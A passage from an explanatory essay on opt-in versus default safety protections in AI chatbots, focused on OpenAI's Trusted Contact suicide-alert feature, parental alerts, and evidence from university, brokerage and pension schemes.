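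Finally, a company can advertise a protection that almost nobody uses. When OpenAI announced its parental controls, Fairplay (2025) replied that a company can announce controls and still endanger children. Golin told Engadget that the new alerts for eating disorders felt more like public relations than careful thought about what teenagers need. So (2026) reports in *Tech Justice Law demands transparency as OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for Teens* that Meetali Jain of the advocacy group Tech Justice Law argued that OpenAI couldn't be held to its word if it policed itself.

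The criticism doesn't depend on OpenAI's motives, which outsiders can't prove and which may include both good publicity and a useful tool. OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact had "good adoption" but gave no numbers. Readers can't tell whether that means one user in five or one in five thousand, and they may well assume the feature protects more people than it does.

### Designs in between

Companies have more options than a safety setting that users must turn on or one that users can't turn off. None of these options has good published evidence from chatbots, so the case for each depends mostly on evidence from other products.

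Bristol's scheme, which is close to active choice at sign-up, got more than 90% of students to opt in. The pension study by Carroll and colleagues found that far more employees joined when they had to say yes or no. But active choice is a more reliable way to learn what people want than to raise uptake, since most of the British broadband customers who were asked about filters declined them.

For comparison, American stockbrokers have had to make reasonable efforts since 2018 to get the name of a trusted contact from each customer who opens a personal account, someone the firm can call if it suspects fraud or dementia. *Regulatory Notice 22-31*, from the industry regulator FINRA, says that asking is normally enough and that a customer who names nobody can still open the account. It recommends making customers either name someone or actively decline, so that they can't ignore the question.

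ThinkAdvisor's *Here's What a 'Trusted Contact' Is, and Isn't* (2023) reports that only 38% of respondents to a late 2022 survey said they had authorised a trusted contact. Many may have opened their accounts before the rule, and others may have skipped the question. Some had probably forgotten their answer. At Bristol, only a quarter of survey respondents recalled opting in, although the real share was above 90% according to the university's records. The brokers' records would be much better evidence than the survey.

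**Protective defaults that are easy to leave** have the best evidence behind them, from pensions, account security and TikTok's daily limit for teenagers. They also address Altman's concern about freedom, since anyone can change the setting. If the company gives every user the same default, it doesn't need to check anyone's age, which removes one of EFF's main objections.

The weakness of a protective default is that a company can talk users out of it, as American banks did with overdraft protection. The default also has to suit the product. In *A reckoning on social media addiction came late for many kids* (2026), experts told ABC News that the protections in Meta's settlement don't transfer easily to AI because young people use it differently. A two-hour limit on Instagram mostly means a teenager watches fewer videos, while the same limit on ChatGPT could cut them off halfway through an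 essay.

Requiring a parent's consent keeps nearly all younger teenagers inside Instagram's restrictions, but it works badly for teenagers whose parents are hostile or never respond. The GUARD Act, another bill in Congress, would go further and ban under-18s from using AI companions. EFF points out that the bill gives parents no way to consent and users no way to appeal a wrong age estimate.

With a delay, users can change the setting on their own, but the change takes effect later. For example, a 16-year-old who turned off quiet hours at midnight would have to wait until the next night to use ChatGPT late. No company appears to have published a test of this on a chatbot. *The Limits of Defaults* offers some indirect support. In its experiments, defaults had little or no effect on people who took longer to decide. If that carries over, a delay would give people time to work out what they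 want. A delay suits quiet hours, because the temptation comes at night and fades by morning, but it would be a poor choice for a filter that is blocking health information someone needs now.

A small study by Nezhad and colleagues suggests that people use a privacy control more when it appears just as they need it. Such prompts work best when the protection takes effect at once, such as deleting a name from a message, and are less useful when it takes days to set up.

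### How Trusted Contact works

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the feature on 7 May. To turn it on, an adult names one other adult in the settings menu, and that person has a week to accept. If they decline or don't answer, the user has to invite someone else. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* says the feature is available only on personal accounts, so users can't set it up on an account provided by an employer or university.

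Once the contact has accepted, OpenAI's software looks for conversations that suggest a serious risk of suicide. If it finds one, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. Trained reviewers then look at the case, and OpenAI aims to complete this review in under an hour. If they agree that the risk is serious, the contact gets a short message saying that suicide came up and asking them to check in. The message doesn't include any of the chat.

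Warning the user first is fairer than secretly alerting the contact, and it gives the user a chance to call the contact themselves. Of the Bristol students who explained their refusal, 28 said they would rather tell their contact themselves. The warning may also lead some users to stop typing or to remove the contact, which they can do at any time. OpenAI hasn't said how often either happens.

NPR tried to find out how people learn about Trusted Contact. Its reporter already used ChatGPT and had never seen the feature mentioned. A colleague then signed up for the first time on her phone, and nothing in the process mentioned it either. When she asked ChatGPT about it aloud, it suggested she was thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature wasn't yet available in voice conversations, but that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to someone who is typing and seems to be in serious distress.

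That suggestion comes late. Suppose a man in crisis names his sister at 11 pm, and she opens the invitation at noon the next day. OpenAI can't alert her during those 13 hours, however clearly he describes what he is planning. It would be better for ChatGPT to start by encouraging him to phone her and giving him a hotline number than by sending him to a settings page.

Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention charity, tried the set-up steps and found them simple, but said someone who was very upset might find them harder to follow. In focus groups held by her charity, people who had experienced suicidal thoughts liked the idea of choosing a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before any emergency.

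### Could Trusted Contact be a default?

OpenAI can't turn Trusted Contact on for everyone, because it doesn't know whom to contact. Guessing would be dangerous. The person a user mentions most often might be a violent partner, and even a well-meant message would reveal something about the user's health that they may have told nobody else.

The contact's agreement is less essential. Stockbrokers may record a trusted contact without telling that person, and if OpenAI did the same, more users would have a contact. But responding to a message about suicide is much harder than answering a call about a customer's new address, and a former flatmate who had never agreed to the role might ignore the message or handle it badly. OpenAI's stricter rule that the contact must agree seems right, although it will leave some people who try to set up the feature without a contact.

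OpenAI could ask every adult to name a trusted contact or decline, either at sign-up or after a few weeks of use. NPR estimates that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT. If 2% of them had a trusted contact, the feature would cover about 20,000 people. If OpenAI asked everyone, 40% of these users named someone and three-quarters of those contacts accepted, it would cover 30%, or about 300,000 people. These percentages are invented, but they show how much coverage could depend on asking.

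An AI product probably can't expect to match Bristol's 91%. Students know their university and expect it to look after them, while a person trying out a chatbot may find it odd or alarming to be asked whom to call if they become suicidal. Still, the willingness to have someone contacted seems real. In a survey of 14,072 British undergraduates cited by Linton and colleagues, 66% would be happy for their university to contact their parents if they were in extreme difficulty, another 15% would be happy with this in any circumstances, and only 18% said never.

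It isn't known whether the messages help. HuffPost UK's *How Bristol University Is Trying To Prevent Student Suicides* reports that Bristol contacted the parents of 36 students through its scheme in one academic year, but not how those students fared. Golin suggested that OpenAI try its eating disorder alerts on a small group first and check whether the teenagers do better. A similar trial would be worth running for Trusted Contact.

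### Which protections can a company preset?

Trusted Contact needs information and agreement that only particular people can give. Most other protections in a chatbot don't.

| Protection | What the company needs first | Could it be on for everyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline details in a crisis | The user's country | Yes |
| Refusing instructions for suicide | Nothing | Yes |
| No training on chats | Nothing | Yes |
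| Sensitive content filter | Nothing, or an age estimate if only minors get it | Yes |
| Quiet hours | A bedtime | Yes, with standard hours that people can change |
| Alerts to a teenager's parent | The parent's contact details | Only if the company collects them at sign-up |
| Trusted Contact | A name, and both people's agreement | No, but the question could be |

Companies shouldn't necessarily preset every protection they can. Default quiet hours would annoy adults who work nights, and many adults would object to a strict content filter. But companies could preset the protections in the first five rows, so making them opt-in is a choice.

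Alerts to parents are the hardest case for opt-in safety. In September 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI would try to contact the parents of a user under 18 who had suicidal thoughts, and would contact the authorities if it couldn't reach the parents and harm was imminent. He didn't say that a parent would have to opt in. By August 2026 OpenAI was telling Engadget that it sent alerts only to parents with linked accounts. It didn't say what it would do if a teenager's messages about an eating disorder raised an alarm and the account wasn't linked.

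One practical difficulty is that OpenAI usually can't reach a parent who hasn't linked an account. It could require every teenager who signs up to give a parent's email address, and the consent rule in the CHATBOT Act would push companies towards something similar. More parents could then receive alerts, but teenagers who can't safely involve a parent might give a false age, use ChatGPT without logging in or go without it.

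Bristol offers a possible compromise by letting students choose the contact, who doesn't have to be a parent. According to the Office for Students' *Implementing a whole-institution approach to mental health and wellbeing*, the university normally tells the student before contacting anyone, but it may go ahead without consent if it thinks the student's life or vital interests are at stake. OpenAI could ask teenagers to name any adult they trust, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, which would help those whose parents are part of the problem. It would have to check that the adult was real and suitable, which is harder for a chatbot company than for a university, and a 14-year-old might choose badly. But some teenagers who would never link a parent's account might agree to name another adult.
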